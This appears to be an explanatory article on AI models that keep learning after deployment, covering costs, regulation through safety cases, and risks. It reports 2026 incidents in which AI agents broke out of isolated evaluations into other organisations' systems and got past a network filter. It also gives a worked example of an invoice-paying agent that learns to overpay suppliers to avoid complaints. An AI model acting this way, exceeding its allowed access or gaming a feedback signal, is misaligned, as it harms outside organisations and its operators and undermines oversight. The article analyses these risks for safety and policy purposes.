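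Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will take hold first where volume is high, and a rough calculation fits that guess. Suppose a support assistant reads 20,000 tokens of company notes at the start of each of 1,000 conversations a day. At $2 per million tokens, the listed input price of Grok 4.5, this costs $40 a day, or about $15,000 a year. Training the notes into the weights would save that money, but the company would have to train and test the model again whenever a policy changed. At a million conversations a day, reading the notes would cost about $15 million a year, and retraining would look much more attractive.

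Training a model on new information can also work better than having it look that information up in a database, at least for some things. Researchers at Georgia Tech wrote fictional news from 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know the answers, and used a method called Synapse to train three open models on it. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% under another training method. The advantage was especially clear on questions that linked several events. But the models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, and looking those up still worked better. The researchers recommend combining training with lookup.

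### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 after their agents gained access to other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

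Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

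These incidents are relevant to whether learning in use will spread. The agents escaped from settings that their developers had meant to isolate, and an agent that learned in use would have no such isolation, because it would be training while connected to customers' files and accounts. None of these agents was learning from customers, so the incidents don't show that learning in use failed.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Such a rule would be awkward for a product that keeps training while in use. If every update needed its own safety case, a product updated every five hours would need about 1,750 a year.

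A rule limited to very large training runs could have the opposite fault. If it covered only runs that use at least 1,000 units of computing power, and each update used one unit, no update would ever need a safety case. But after 1,000 updates, or about seven months, the model would have received as much extra training as a run that needs one. A regulator could instead count all the training since the last safety case, and let one case cover a defined range of updates. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work roughly this way.

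The effect of a pause would also depend on the system's design. Cursor could stop training Composer and keep serving the last checkpoint. A system that trains on the same machines that answer users would need a way to turn off learning and a tested checkpoint to serve instead. Text memory might fall outside the rule entirely because it doesn't change the weights. That would give developers another reason to prefer it, which would mostly be good for safety.

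### Will the best learners stay inside the laboratories?

Some safety researchers expect AI companies to keep their most capable learning systems largely to themselves. They think readable, limited updates could be enough for most office work, while the hardest problems, such as cancer research, may need a model that can change its weights without a fixed limit. A company could use that model internally, share it with a few trusted partners and sell tested snapshots of it to everyone else. It would replace each snapshot with a newer one as soon as it finished testing the new one.

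This is a plausible extension of what the companies do now, but competition could disrupt it. If someone released an open model that learned without limits and did much better work than the snapshots, the companies would be under pressure to sell their own learners. Regulators might also object to a wide gap between the systems a company uses and the ones outsiders can test.

A learner used only inside a laboratory can also have effects outside it, as Hugging Face discovered. The learner might have less feedback to learn from, since a laboratory with 5,000 employees would generate far less than Cursor's roughly one million daily users do. User feedback matters less in mathematics or biology, where a proof checker or an experiment can supply feedback instead, so internal learners may develop first in research.

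### Why a good record doesn't transfer

Suppose a company has trained a code-completion model on live feedback for a year without serious trouble, and now uses the same method for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

In both jobs the system handles 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. Programmers see each code suggestion before it takes effect and reject nine out of ten bad ones, whatever the mistake is, so training on their reactions reduces every kind of error.

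The payment errors are different. At first the agent underpays 500 suppliers and overpays 500 others, each by $100. Suppliers complain about 90% of the underpayments but only 5% of the overpayments. The agent learns to avoid complaints, so it pays the larger amount when an invoice is unclear.

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Underpayments | 500 | 0 |
| Overpayments | 500 | 1,000 |
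| Complaints | 475 | 50 |
| Amount overpaid | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Complaints fall by 89%, so the new agent would do very well in an A/B test that measured complaints. It still makes 1,000 mistakes, and the company now overpays twice as much money, which it couldn't recover by restoring the old checkpoint.

The year of code completion was good evidence that the training is stable and that engineers can replace a bad checkpoint quickly. But no amount of code completion data could show whether suppliers report payment errors that benefit them. The company would have to check that in its accounts department, for example by auditing a random sample of payments before it let the agent learn from complaints.
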